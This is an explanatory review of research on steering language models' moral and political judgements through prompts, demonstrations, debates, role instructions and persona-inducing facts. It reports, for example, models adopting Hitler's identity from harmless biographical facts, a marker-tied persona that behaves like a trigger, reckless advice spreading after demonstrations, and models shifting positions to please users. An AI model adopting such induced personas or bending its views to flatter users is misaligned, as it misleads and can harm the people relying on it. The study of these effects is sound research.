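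The models' written reasoning suggests why. They tend to treat a user's wishes as pressure they should discount. After reading a piece of hearsay, DeepSeek wrote, "Maybe it's a test of whether you are influenced by such suggestions." They treat demonstrations as clues to what answers the task calls for. After three examples that favoured right-handed people, Grok noticed the pattern and looked for a theory that would value them more. DeepSeek concluded from another set that the task gave priority to the rich. On this account, more thinking makes the model better at finding the rule behind the examples, which it then applies.

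The triage results have another possible explanation. Models saved the larger group in 97% of uncued choices with reasoning and 82% without, so a one-line appeal may be less able to change their choices when they reason. The demonstrations always show the smaller group being saved, which directly contradicts the principle of saving more lives, and some models inferred the rule "choose the option that saves fewer". But BBQ has no group sizes, and demonstrations gained just as much influence there, so this explanation can't be complete.

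A model's written reasoning is imperfect evidence of what influenced its choice, because a cue could have a strong effect even when the reasoning never mentioned it.

The pattern also does not hold everywhere. On DailyDilemmas, demonstrations were weaker than user preferences and emotional appeals, and reasoning did not clearly reduce steerability. GPT-5.2's response to demonstrations on triage rose only from 0.40 to 0.57. Qwen with reasoning failed to give a valid answer in 61.3% of cases after demonstrations favouring the rich and 14.6% after those favouring the poor, so its results for demonstrations favouring the rich come from a minority of its attempts. Three examples is also a small number, and experiments with larger sets give more direct evidence of how demonstrations work.

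### Details that ought to matter

A model that never changed its verdict in response to the prompt would be a poor moral adviser. If a user adds that the lie they are considering would hide a crime, the answer should change. Blandfort and colleagues acknowledge this and leave open which kinds of steerability are acceptable. Their own cues differ in how relevant they are to the moral question. Pleasing the user is no reason to let someone die, while a survey is at least weak evidence of what people consider right.

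Sauter and Schirmer changed moral dilemmas in ways that moral psychologists know to affect human judgement. They took 302 ambiguous dilemmas in which one action breaks a rule, such as "do not kill" or "do not break the law", and had GPT-4o rewrite each in up to three ways. One version stated the good that breaking the rule would do ("to prevent greater loss of life"). Another described the victims' suffering vividly, with details such as terrified screams. The third replaced strangers with people close to the decision-maker.

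Nearly all of the 22 models moved towards breaking the rule, most by 5 to 15 percentage points. Spelling out the benefits had the largest effect on average, though Claude Sonnet 4.5 responded more to suffering and close relationships. Newer releases from OpenAI and Anthropic were less sensitive to context than older ones, while newer releases of open models such as Llama and DeepSeek were more sensitive.

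All three rewrites favour breaking the rule, and no matching set favours keeping it. The extra detail may therefore have only made the models' answers more random, which would also look like a move towards rule-breaking because most of the models started well below 50%. There is some reason to doubt this, since added randomness would have shifted the most rule-abiding models furthest, and Sauter and Schirmer found that models moved by about the same amount wherever they started.

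Whether the models were right to change their judgements depends on how the dilemma was rewritten. A greater loss of life is a reason to break a rule, and if the original left the stakes vague, the new version arguably adds a fact. Mentioning screams adds little information when the reader already knows there are hostages. Moral philosophers disagree about family. Some hold that we owe more to our own children than to strangers, and others that every life counts the same. A 10-point shift could therefore be good judgement in one dilemma and a bias in another, and the average doesn't show which.

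One way around this is to test whether the same changes shift models' and people's judgements alike. Sauter and Schirmer gave 20 of the dilemmas to 132 people, each of whom saw only one version of each dilemma. People's judgements shifted in the same direction as the models' and by similar amounts, but people responded most to relationships (12.2 points), then to suffering (10.5), and least to consequences (8.3). GPT-4o mini matched the human verdict in 65% of the original dilemmas, the best result among the models reported in detail, but there was only a loose relationship between which scenarios shifted its judgements and which shifted people's.

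This last comparison is weak. With 20 dilemmas, a correlation has to exceed about 0.45 to be distinguishable from chance, and only 3 of the 18 reported for the best-matched models do. Agreement with people is a limited standard anyway, because people also change their verdicts for bad reasons.

### Stories that ought not to matter

Some experiments have found that people are more helpful near the smell of cinnamon rolls and less helpful near a noisy lawnmower. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) tested for a similar effect in language models. They collected short stories that were pleasant (a picnic), neutral (getting ready for work) or unpleasant (a foul smell), and left out anything serious enough to excuse a person from their duties. In the main experiment, the prompt began with one of these stories, written in the second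 person, and continued with "Later" and a moral choice.

Unpleasant stories made all four models less likely to follow moral rules than pleasant or neutral ones did. The effect was largest in Llama 3.2 3B, which became over 30 points less likely to take the rule-following action even in clear-cut cases, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run. Most of that drop was unrelated to mood. Every kind of story made this model follow the rules less often, and the gap between unpleasant and neutral stories was not much more than 10 points in any model. Much of the drop came from the mere presence of extra text, as with the household objects in D'Avenia and Basile's political test.

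Three of the four models had only 3 or 4 billion parameters. The fourth, GPT-4.1, became less rule-abiding in the clear-cut cases after unpleasant stories, but its answers did not change significantly from the baseline on ambiguous dilemmas, everyday judgements of other people or Reddit quarrels. Qwen3 4B, by contrast, became over 20 points more likely to call other people's everyday actions wrong.

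Irrelevant text can sway larger models too. In a side experiment by Blandfort and colleagues, a false piece of arithmetic at the end of the prompt lowered GPT-5.2's preference for saving the poor by about 11 points, even with reasoning. The arithmetic had no bearing on whom to save, so this shift was unjustified. DeepSeek with reasoning did not react to it.

### Ten rounds of argument

Geng and colleagues had pairs of models discuss moral dilemmas and borderline safety requests for ten rounds. In one test, the models debated, each defending its own side. In another, one model tried to persuade the other with an assigned technique, such as citing facts or telling stories that evoke empathy. After the discussions, the researchers repeated the original question and counted how often the answer had changed.

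GPT-5 changed its stated position in 54.7% of cases after debate and in 72.7% after persuasion with facts. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its position in 24.9% of cases after debate and in 27.2% after persuasion with facts. The open models DeepSeek V3.1 and GPT-OSS-120B changed theirs after debate in 44.4% and 24.4% of cases, respectively.

The researchers picked questions on which the models disagreed, which are likely to be close calls, so these figures don't apply to moral questions in general. They kept 60 of the 600 dilemmas they generated, 30 for the closed models and 30 for the open ones, and chose safety requests that one model had answered and another had refused. GPT-5's opponent was Claude, which often refused the safety requests and argued that they might be harmful, so some of GPT-5's movement was probably towards caution.

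Geng and colleagues also report no control in which a model answered the same question twice with nothing in between. On a close call, a model that picks option A in 70% of fresh conversations will give two different answers 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3) without anyone arguing with it. Chance alone could therefore produce much of the change seen in Claude or GPT-OSS, but it could hardly produce GPT-5's 72.7%. If a model's tendencies stay the same, two independent answers to a yes-or-no question differ at most half the time, so GPT-5's tendencies must have changed, unless the selection happened to favour questions on which its first answer was a fluke. The 54.7% after debate, from about 180 answers, is too close to 50% to show such a change by itself.

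The actions the models said they would take changed less than their stated positions in GPT-5 (40.6% after debate) and more in Claude (40.0%). Stated positions mostly changed in the first few rounds, while the chosen actions kept changing as the conversation continued. The measure is rough because a model judge had to sort each plan into support or opposition. In one example, a city official must decide whether artists without all their permits may perform. The model allowed the show with a noise limit, a curfew and a trial period, which the judge counted as support. A slightly stricter compromise might have counted as opposition.

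Other work suggests that models also change their positions when people argue with them. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), people who debated a chatbot hardly changed their opinions, while the chatbot's stance moved steadily towards theirs, especially when it had information about them. Tan, Chin and colleagues found in *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* that sustained misleading arguments left GPT-4o with 27.3% accuracy on a demanding knowledge test. Huang, Kwak and An (2026) tried to persuade six models and found the most extreme compliance in the smallest, Llama 3.2 3B.

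Models' receptiveness to an argument also seems to depend on who makes it. *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026) reports that several families of models adopted positions more readily from left-leaning users than from right-leaning ones. The difference remained when the experimenters varied users' politics independently of the positions they defended, so agreement with left-wing positions doesn't fully explain it. Further training on other political material could substantially change which users the models were most receptive to.

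### Reading a book

In the reading experiments, Geng and colleagues gave models long extracts from 14 political texts, up to 80,000 words each, and asked only for a summary. Seven texts were conservative, such as Russell Kirk's *The Conservative Mind*, and seven were progressive, such as John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice*. Before and after, the models took sides on 51 policy questions and used tools to carry out small tasks in which each choice represented a political position. In a research condition, the models instead looked up the same works on the web and took notes.

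| Model | Stated positions changed: reading | Stated positions changed: research | Actions changed: reading | Actions changed: research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 13.5% | 1.7% | 10.1% | 9.9% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 18.4% | 10.6% | 17.8% | 14.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.0% | 9.5% | 25.6% | 23.6% |
| Grok 4 | 27.2% | 10.8% | 23.3% | 24.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 6.7% | 5.3% | 15.6% | 10.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 12.2% | 10.1% | 9.1% | 8.1% |

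(Some of these figures differ from the averages of the paper's own results for each book, which give 10.4% for GPT-5's stated positions after reading and 32.5% for Grok's actions.)

Again, no condition had the models simply answer twice, but the research condition can partly serve as a control, because any change after research includes ordinary variation between answers as well as the effect of the research. GPT-5's stated positions changed by only 1.7% after research, so ordinary variation can't account for the 13.5% or the 10.4% change after reading. DeepSeek V3.1's changed barely more after reading than after research, so there may be little change beyond ordinary variation to explain.

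The same comparison casts doubt on the measured changes in GPT-5's actions, which were 10.1% after reading whole books and 9.9% after research that left its stated positions almost unchanged. Research may change the model's actions without changing its stated positions, but it is equally possible that about a tenth of its actions differ whenever the task is repeated. Some tasks also measure political views only loosely. In one, a model at a border post turns away an applicant whose documents are missing, and the judge counts this as support for stricter immigration controls.

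Grok's 27.2% is an average over all 14 texts. Grok changed 34% of its answers on average after the conservative books and 20% after the progressive ones. When the researchers asked for agreement on a scale from 0 to 100, conservative books moved Grok away from its original side by 10 to 56 points, while progressive books moved it by about one point at most in either direction. Many of the changed answers after progressive books may therefore have been ordinary variation. Geng and colleagues suggest that the models had more room to move to the right because they started on the left.

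The researchers blanked out up to 200 of the sentences closest in meaning to each policy question, and Grok still changed its answers about as often after reading the conservative texts. They concluded that a book's overall framing matters more than what it says about a particular topic. They also tested Grok with only the most relevant sentences. Ten of these changed 77% of its answers to the ten questions used in this test, compared with 90% for the full text, and fifty had the same effect as the whole book. Either the general tone or a few relevant sentences therefore seems to be enough to change answers, at least for Grok, which changed its answers more than any other model.

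## Experiments with few-shot demonstrations

In the audit by Blandfort and colleagues, three worked examples shifted life-and-death choices more than any one-sentence cue did. Other researchers have varied the number of examples from one to more than a hundred. The effect of each additional example depends heavily on how many came before it.

### Examples as evidence

A person who overhears a stranger answering questions soon forms an idea of what kind of person is speaking and can guess the next answer. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, build a mathematical model of few-shot prompting on much the same idea. They treat the examples as evidence for a hidden *concept*, such as "these answers come from someone who thinks nothing is right or wrong". By Bayes' rule, the odds of the concept after the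 examples equal the prior odds multiplied by a factor for how much better the concept explains the examples than its absence does. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

log-odds after N examples = b + γ × N^(1−α)

Here b is the logarithm of the prior odds (the odds before any examples), and γ sets how strongly the examples count. Earlier experiments had found diminishing returns that follow a power law, so Bigelow and colleagues multiply the total evidence, which would otherwise grow in proportion to N, by N^(−α), with α between 0 and 1. If α is 0.5, the evidence grows with the square root of N, and doubling it takes four times as many examples.

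The probability of an answer that fits the concept is then 1/(1 + e^(−log-odds)). For a concept that starts out unlikely, it follows an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at first, then steep, then flat again as it approaches 100%.

In an invented example, each demonstration shows a doctor preferring a comforting lie to the truth. The prior odds that the model will also prefer the lie are 1 to 99, so b is −ln 99, or −4.6, and the evidence from N examples is 1.5 × √N. After four examples, the log-odds are −4.6 + 3.0 = −1.6, a probability of 17%. The last column of the table shows a second model that responds to the examples in the same way but has prior odds of 1 to 9.

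| Examples | Evidence | Prefers the lie (prior odds 1 to 99) | Prefers the lie (prior odds 1 to 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1% | 10% |
| 1 | 1.5 | 4% | 33% |
| 4 | 3.0 | 17% | 69% |
| 9 | 4.5 | 48% | 91% |
| 16 | 6.0 | 80% | 98% |

The midpoint, where both answers are equally likely, comes where the evidence cancels the prior:

N* = (−b/γ)^(1/(1−α))

For the first model this is (4.6/1.5)², or about 9 examples, and for the second it is (2.2/1.5)², or about 2. With three examples, the number used in the audit, the first model would prefer the lie 12% of the time and the second 60%. A researcher who tested only three examples might conclude that the first model was hard to influence, when it only needed a few more.

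### Testing the curve

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on five sets of questions from an existing benchmark, each covering one outlook: moral nihilism, the belief that life has no meaning, psychopathy, Machiavellianism or narcissism. Each set has 1,000 questions asking whether the model would make a given statement. The answer that fits the outlook is "yes" for half of the statements and "no" for the other half.

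The researchers put between 0 and 128 answered questions before a new one, drawing 100 random sequences for each number of examples. They read the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" directly from the model. They also combined the examples with *activation steering*, which adds a fixed pattern to a model's internal activity as it processes the prompt. In the formula, steering adds a constant to the log-odds, as if the prior had changed. In the experiments, steering towards the outlook made the curve rise after fewer examples.

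On held-out data, the correlation between predicted and observed probabilities averaged 0.98 for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and 0.97 for Gemma 2 9B. The formula also predicted the midpoints well, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97.

These figures are less impressive than they look. Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on steering strengths they had held back, but they had fitted it to the same outlooks and numbers of examples at other strengths. The result shows that the formula describes the curves well, but not that it can predict the curve for a new outlook before the experiment is run. Correlation is also a lenient measure here, because many S-shaped formulas would score highly when probabilities run from nearly 0 to nearly 1. The researchers also picked outlooks that models reject at first but adopt within 128 examples, where an S-curve is easiest to see.

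The main tests cover only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and yes/no answers. In smaller follow-ups, Llama 3.1 70B gave a correlation of 0.98 and matched the outlooks after just a few examples, while the correlation was lower, at 0.87, for traits that models already express, such as an interest in science. In another follow-up, the examples labelled sentences from financial news as positive, neutral or negative, but with the labels swapped. The formula fitted this task too (0.96), though the model needed far more examples. All of these models date from 2024, and none had to express an opinion in its own words. The formula also fits averages over many prompts better than individual results, so it's a poor guide to what any one prompt will do.

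### A character assembled from harmless facts

A February 2026 post by Berczi, Kim and colleagues applies the formula to open-ended answers. It builds on fine-tuning experiments in which training a model on harmless facts about a historical figure made it adopt that figure's outlook on unrelated subjects, an effect known as *weird generalisation*. Berczi and colleagues wanted to know whether a prompt could produce the same effect without training.

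The researchers wrote first-person question-and-answer pairs about the life of Adolf Hitler. Each pair was true and harmless by itself. In one, the speaker says he was born in Austria near the German border, and others covered favourite music and daily habits. No single fact identified him, and none concerned politics or ethics. The researchers put different numbers of these pairs in the prompt of Llama 3.3 70B and then asked it one more question.

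Five of the final questions were about the speaker's identity: full name, birthplace, mother's name, father's name and year of birth. Five others were not biographical, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, what it thought about men and women, and which historical figures it would invite to dinner. The researchers asked each question 20 times in separate conversations. They used GPT-4o mini to judge whether the identity answers matched Hitler and to give the other answers an *alignment* score from 0 to 100, with low scores for harmful views.

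With about six facts in the prompt, half of the identity answers were Hitler's. The increase followed an S-curve that the belief-dynamics formula fitted well. The alignment score fell over the same range, from about 92 to about 53. (The post also gives a score of 20 to 30 with 32 facts, so the 53 presumably comes from a shorter prompt.)

The identity result is less surprising, because a model that has just read six facts about a man's life can give his birthplace by continuing the biography. The alignment result is more interesting, because none of the facts concern how to rule the world, but its size depends on the questions. On a broader set of 38, which included everyday life, science and the place of AI in society, the score fell only from 91 to 74. Many of these questions, especially those about AI and society, are unlikely to reveal Hitler's views. On the subset designed to detect harmful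 views, which was larger than the original set of five, the score fell from 91 to 68. The five original questions therefore overstate how much the model's answers would change in ordinary use. The score of 53 is also an average, so it could mean that most answers were dubious or that some were appalling and the rest harmless.

GPT-4.1 resisted more. It identified as Hitler in up to about 90% of its answers to identity questions, but its alignment score never fell below about 70. Adopting a name is therefore partly separate from adopting the views that go with it. Among the open models, Qwen3-Next 80B was harder to move than Llama, and GPT-OSS 120B was harder still.

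In another test, however, GPT-4.1 was less resistant than Llama. The examples came from the Terminator films, in which the machine is a killer in 1984 and a protector in 1995. When the prompt set the year as 1984, Llama gave villainous answers about 30% of the time after 32 examples. GPT-4.1 did so 44% of the time after a single example and levelled off at 70 to 79%. When the year was 1995, both models gave villainous answers only 2 to 8% of the time.

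Sturgeon and colleagues used the same method on Llama 3.3 70B with 15 historical personas, including Charles Darwin, Marie Curie and generic figures such as a Victorian spiritualist. On average, the model adopted the identity in 0.3% of answers after 4 facts, 10% after 6, 25% after 10 and 50% after 32. This rise is much slower than the one for Hitler, but the average combines very different cases. Adoption reached 80 to 100% for the best-known figures and stayed at zero for the most obscure. A few facts may identify a famous person, whereas facts about an obscure one could fit many people. Averaging steep curves with different midpoints also produces a gentle slope, so the slow average rise is compatible with the S-curve.

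### Where the facts had no effect

Three other sets of examples from the earlier fine-tuning work (German cities, Israeli dishes and bird names) produced essentially no change of persona, even with 90 examples in the prompt. Berczi and colleagues suggest that a prompt can bring out only a coherent character that appears widely in the model's training data, and that lists of cities or dishes don't point to such a character.

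This may be part of the explanation, but it doesn't fit the bird-name result very well. Sturgeon and colleagues describe how fine-tuning a model on old-fashioned bird names made it behave like someone living in the 1800s. The model must therefore have already been capable of playing such a character, but the prompt failed to bring it out. Perhaps a list of bird names in a prompt has a more obvious explanation, which is that the user wants more bird names.

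### A persona tied to a tag

Berczi and colleagues also built a prompt in which half of the examples were facts about Hitler and half were an ordinary assistant's replies, such as one explaining that an AI has no birthplace. They put start and end markers around each fact about Hitler and left the assistant's replies unmarked. The model answered as Hitler nearly 100% of the time when the final question also had the markers, and stayed closer to its usual behavior when it didn't.

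The researchers then moved the markers to surround the assistant's replies. This reversed the result, and the model now took on the persona when the question was unmarked. Since the content was the same in both versions, the markers must have determined which set of examples the model followed.

The basic formula doesn't cover this case, because it treats all the examples as evidence about a single concept. Equal numbers of examples for and against that concept should then roughly cancel out. To explain the result, we have to assume that the model keeps separate odds for marked and unmarked questions. Testing this prompt with only unmarked questions would have missed most of the effect.

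### Counter-examples

Berczi and colleagues tested whether examples in the prompt can also suppress a persona, in this case one that came from fine-tuning. They trained GPT-4.1 on 90 facts about Hitler and saved a copy of the model after each of five passes through the data. They then filled the prompt with ordinary assistant answers to personal questions. For example, when asked whether it wears glasses, the assistant replies that it has no physical form.

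After two passes, the model answered as Hitler 71% of the time, and the counter-examples recovered 68% of the alignment it had lost. After five passes, it answered as Hitler 99% of the time, and the counter-examples recovered only 14%. For example, if training had cut a model's score from 90 to 50, a 68% recovery would raise it to 77, and a 14% recovery to 56.

Berczi and colleagues explain the difference by adding a term for fine-tuning to the log-odds, alongside the prior and the evidence in the prompt. A rate of 71% corresponds to log-odds of 0.9, and 99% to log-odds of 4.6, so the later model starts about five times as far from the midpoint. This fits the general pattern, but the comparison is loose because the log-odds measure identity, while the recovery figures measure alignment.

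In the copies of the model saved after one and two passes through the training data, four or eight counter-examples made the model more likely to answer as Hitler, and the rate fell only with more. The researchers think that the question-and-answer format initially triggered the persona because it resembled the training data, and that the content of the answers outweighed this effect as more examples were added.

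They also fine-tuned a version that adopted the persona only when a question had a marker. Counter-examples with the marker reduced the persona from 60% of identity answers to none. With unmarked counter-examples, the share rose from 60% to 72%, which the researchers interpret as strengthening the persona. That seems premature, because if each figure comes from 100 answers, as in the main experiment, the difference has a p-value of about 0.07 and could be chance. It is much clearer that the unmarked counter-examples did not reduce the persona.

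### Numbers before a dinner party

*Emergent Inference-Time Semantic Contamination via In-Context Priming* (Abram, 2026) tested examples that have no logical connection to the final question. Earlier researchers had made models broadly harmful by fine-tuning them on insecure code, but saw no such effect when they put up to 256 of the same examples in GPT-4o's prompt. Abram suspected that a more capable model and more suggestive examples might give a different result.

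Every prompt asked for 20 historical or fictional guests for a dinner party. In most of the ten conditions, five examples came first, each a request to think about a number followed by a number as the answer. One condition had no examples, one used arbitrary numbers such as 284, and one replaced the numbers with nonsense words. The other seven used numbers with cultural associations, including lucky numbers (7, 888), emergency and crime codes (911, 187) and codes that neo-Nazis use. Abram ran each condition 100 times on Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6, all Anthropic models. A program then extracted the names and counted those labelled dark or authoritarian in a fixed list.

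Haiku, the smallest model, listed much the same guests in every condition. Sonnet listed more dark figures after every kind of example than with no examples, and in a few cases the neo-Nazi codes led to a guest list made up of Nazi leaders. Opus's shift was two to four times smaller than Sonnet's, and it never produced such a list.

Abram distinguishes the effect of the examples' meaning, as with the neo-Nazi codes, from the effect of having examples at all. When the examples were nonsense words, about 40% of Sonnet's responses were more nonsense instead of answers about the dinner party. Even the lucky numbers made Sonnet's guest lists darker, which is hard to explain by their meaning.

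Some of that may be due to how Abram counted dark figures. Abram classed Napoleon, Julius Caesar and Marie Antoinette as dark but Winston Churchill and Catherine the Great as benign. A guest list with a few more conquerors would therefore count as darker, although many people would happily invite Napoleon to dinner. Classifying a list of Nazi leaders doesn't depend on such fine distinctions. Isolating the effect of meaning also requires comparing the loaded numbers with the arbitrary ones.

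Abram concludes that more capable models are more vulnerable, because smaller ones lack the cultural associations that the effect depends on. Three models from one company are weak evidence for this, especially since the answers of Opus, the most capable, shifted less than Sonnet's. Haiku's stable answers could also mean that it is better at ignoring irrelevant examples, and Abram didn't test whether it had learned what the numbers stood for.

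One response shows that the model could recognise the codes. After naming 20 guests, nearly all of them Nazis or fascists, it wrote that the numbers were hate symbols, apologised and refused to continue. It seems to have applied a theme from the examples to the guest list before objecting to the result.

### Evidence about a character or about the task

In the audit, the models' written reasoning suggested that they treated demonstrations as clues about what the task was. The same interpretation would mean that Llama answers as Hitler because the prompt looks like a request to do so, and that its outlook hasn't changed in any deeper sense.

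The S-curve can't settle the matter, because a "concept" in the formula can be either a task or a character. The formula fitted the financial news sentences almost as well as it fitted the personas, even though swapping labels involves no character.

A more direct test keeps the text the same and changes how the prompt presents it. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used sets of eight pieces of reckless advice about money or extreme sports. One version of the prompt presented the advice as an assistant's answers to users' questions, followed by a new question for the model to answer. The other presented it word for word as extracts from documents. The researchers asked 64 questions, mostly on other subjects, and had a model judge count the coherent answers that expressed clearly harmful views.

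The difference was large for Gemini 3.1 Pro. With demonstrations of bad financial advice, 30.6% of its answers were harmful, but with the documents only 0.6% were. For extreme sports, the figures were 32.3% and 0.8%. The gap hardly changed when the researchers removed every question related to money, danger, health or crime. In one of the remaining questions, a person felt isolated after moving abroad. After the demonstrations, Gemini advised cutting off friends and family at home, but after the documents it suggested learning some of the language and getting to know people.

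Further versions of the prompt showed that the effect required both harmful content and some sign that the model should continue in the same way, and that the question-and-answer layout was not responsible. When the prompt labelled the same pairs as examples of what not to do, none of Gemini's answers were harmful, and when it labelled them as case reports about other people, 0.8% were. When it presented the advice as a record of an assistant's past answers, 3.9% were harmful. This rose to 52.3% when Liu and colleagues added a request to continue in the same manner, and with the same request, even the documents led to 68.0%. The request produced no harmful answers when it followed sensible advice.

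This supports the idea that the model infers what it is supposed to do. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary instruction-following would produce the same pattern, since a model that follows its examples would give bad answers only when the examples are bad. But the effect spread to loneliness and philosophy, so if Gemini was following an instruction, it had to be broader than "give reckless financial advice". An instruction such as "answer as this kind of adviser would" is broad enough, but it is hard to tell apart from a persona.

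Sturgeon and colleagues used their truth probe to measure the effect of examples inside a model. They put 32 facts about a historical figure in Llama 3.3 70B's prompt and scored false statements with the probe. Scores fell by 0.88 less on the probe's scale for falsehoods the figure would have believed than for those the figure would have rejected. This gap was 0.67 with facts drawn at random from the other figures' lives, and about 0.35 with encyclopedia-style facts on unrelated subjects. Much of the change in Llama therefore came from having facts in the prompt, particularly biographical ones, and only a modest part came from whom they described. In the smaller Qwen 3 8B, only facts about the right person produced such a gap. As with system prompts, the examples had little effect overall on what the model internally treated as true.

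Berczi and colleagues report early signs that the model's answers were mixed. Some showed awareness that it was imitating someone, and others did not. Both occurred with the same kind of prompt, so a single explanation may not cover every answer.

The effect also differs widely between recent models. Grok 4.1 gave harmful answers 10.9% of the time with demonstrations of bad financial advice and never with the documents. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 gave no harmful answers in either case. Liu and colleagues collected only 32 answers per condition from these three models, enough to rule out an effect as large as Gemini's, but they could easily have missed a rate of 2 or 3%.

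Adding more examples didn't always strengthen the effect. For bad financial advice, the gap between demonstrations and documents in Gemini was largest with two to eight examples. It shrank in longer prompts because the model refused more often. The belief-dynamics formula can't reproduce this decline, since each added example that fits the concept can only make a matching answer more likely.

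## Experiments with system-style instructions and assigned roles

A standing instruction such as "You are a conservative", "You are a cautious person" or "Reason as a utilitarian" names the target directly, whereas few-shot prompts require the model to infer what the examples have in common. Instructions can therefore work much faster. In tests by Sturgeon and colleagues, a system prompt made Llama 3.3 70B identify as a historical figure every time, while 32 facts did so only half the time.

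Instructions in a system prompt have another advantage, which is that developers train models to give them priority over what the user writes.

### Which instruction wins

An *instruction hierarchy* is an order of priority among the sources of text in a prompt. If the system prompt asks for French and the user asks for German, the model should answer in French. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) describes one way to train a model to follow this order. Claude Sonnet 4 rewrote half of the user prompts in a dataset to contradict the system prompt, and training rewarded the model for following the system prompt while still helping with the rest of the request. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) reports that stating the order of priority in the prompt helps little.

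The training doesn't always succeed. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave eight open models 41 pairs of incompatible instructions, such as to answer in plain prose and to answer in JSON, a data format. When the prompt contained only one instruction from a pair, every model followed it at least 94% of the time. When the system prompt contained one and the user's message the other, the share of replies that followed the system prompt ranged from 10%, in Llama 3.1 8B, to 96%.

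As a control, the researchers put both instructions in the user's message. Gemma 4 31B followed an instruction 45 points more often when it came from the system prompt than when it came first in the user's message. Llama 3.1 8B followed it 29 points less often. Gemma 3 27B showed almost no difference, possibly because its chat format puts the system prompt inside the user's message.

Just before the reply began, a simple classifier could nevertheless predict from Llama's internal activity whether the reply would follow the system prompt. Its accuracy was 97%, compared with 80% for a classifier given only which instructions and styles the prompt contained. On four of the conflicts, activation steering in one layer raised the share of replies that followed the system prompt from 13% to 53%. Llama's internal activity therefore reflects the conflict, and training could presumably change how the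 model resolves it.

A similar conflict arises when the system prompt assigns a role and the user argues for the other side. But Balp-Straffon and colleagues tested only format, wording and content requirements that a program can check, and they leave open whether conflicts over meaning work the same way.

### Political roles

*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* had seven open models take the Political Compass Test as each of 200,000 invented people, such as a French filmmaker or a Sri Lankan athletics coach. The models then repeated the test with "right-authoritarian" or "left-libertarian" added to each description. The table gives the average change in score for five of the models. Positive numbers indicate a shift to the right on the economic axis and towards authoritarianism on the social axis.

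| Model | "Right-authoritarian": economic | "Right-authoritarian": social | "Left-libertarian": economic | "Left-libertarian": social |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | +1.42 | +2.66 | +0.68 | −1.25 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +1.59 | +1.36 | +2.83 | −0.40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +4.52 | +3.71 | −0.74 | −0.95 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | +4.67 | +7.18 | −1.02 | −1.90 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | +5.55 | +6.88 | −1.77 | −2.35 |

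Most of the models moved further under the right-wing label, partly because they started on the left-libertarian side and had more room to move. That can't explain why three of the four small models moved to the *right* on economics when given the left-libertarian role. They may have taken "libertarian" in its American sense of someone who favours free markets. Rewording the original prompt moved Qwen2.5 7B by only about 0.2 points on this axis, so its 2.83-point move to the right is real. Mistral's is less certain because rewording moved it by 0.4 points. In a small check, GPT-5.1 moved in similar directions.

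Roles without an added label also moved the scores. A model scored to the right of its average when playing a business person and to the left when playing a historian, although some of the role descriptions contained political hints.

Because the Political Compass Test forces a choice, these are changes in the models' answers, not just their tone. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) instead asked five models, including o4-mini and DeepSeek V3.1, for short, open-ended opinions on news items that involved a policy trade-off. The system prompt assigned the model one of three political types from a Pew classification of Americans: Outsider Left, Stressed Sideliners, or Faith and Flag Conservatives. Some prompts also described the user as one of these types, gave the user's opinion, or both. Three model judges scored each reply from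 −10 (left) to +10 (right).

The assigned role explained 25% of the variation in DeepSeek's scores and about 21% for Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. For o4-mini, the description of the user explained more of the variation than the model's own role (14.5% against 11.2%). But the role hardly affected how far a user could move the model, explaining at most 1.3% of the variation in the size of those shifts. A model in a conservative role starts further to the right, but a left-wing user moves it left about as far as it would in a different role.

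The assigned role didn't protect models against the user's opinion, as might be expected if models prioritize system text. This may be because the two don't strictly conflict, since a conservative can agree with a left-wing user on a particular point. The descriptions of the user were also in the system prompt, so only the user's stated opinion tested system text against user text. The scores are also rough, because the judges' average correlated with human ratings at only 0.63 on 100 replies, and a judge may count a change of tone as a change of position.

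Studies of moral verdicts are less exposed to this problem. In *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (2025), models with assigned roles judged who was to blame in moral dilemmas. Models with authoritarian-right roles blamed the narrator most, and those with libertarian-left roles did so least. Age, gender, country and personality also had significant effects, but social class did not.

Such effects are easy to overrate. In an older test, *MoCa* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared an early GPT-3.5 model's verdicts on 62 moral stories with those of human participants. The model agreed with people on 32% of the stories without a role, 37% with the best role and 19% with the worst. With so few stories, the improvement is well within the margin of error, and picking the best of several roles after seeing the results exaggerates it. The drop to 19% is more convincing, though picking the worst role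 afterwards exaggerates it too.

### Caricatures

A role prompt can give a group opinions that its members don't hold. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) compared simulated Korean citizens with a real survey and found an average gap of 29 percentage points across demographic groups. On a divisive question about environmental policy, 32% of the simulated people aged 60 and over chose the first option, compared with 53% of real respondents that age. The simulation put demographic groups in the right order in only 10 of 22 comparisons, which is no better than chance.

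Researchers sometimes exaggerate a persona's opinions when they write the role. *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (2026) attributes polarisation in simulated social networks to how researchers construct the personas. It builds its own personas from an American election survey in which respondents rated how warmly they felt towards parties and organisations. Anything rated 10 or less goes on a list of things the persona hates, and anything rated 90 or more goes on a list of things it loves. The persona appears in the system prompt of every call to the model, so a respondent who dislikes a party but seldom thinks about it becomes a character who is reminded of hating it before every decision.

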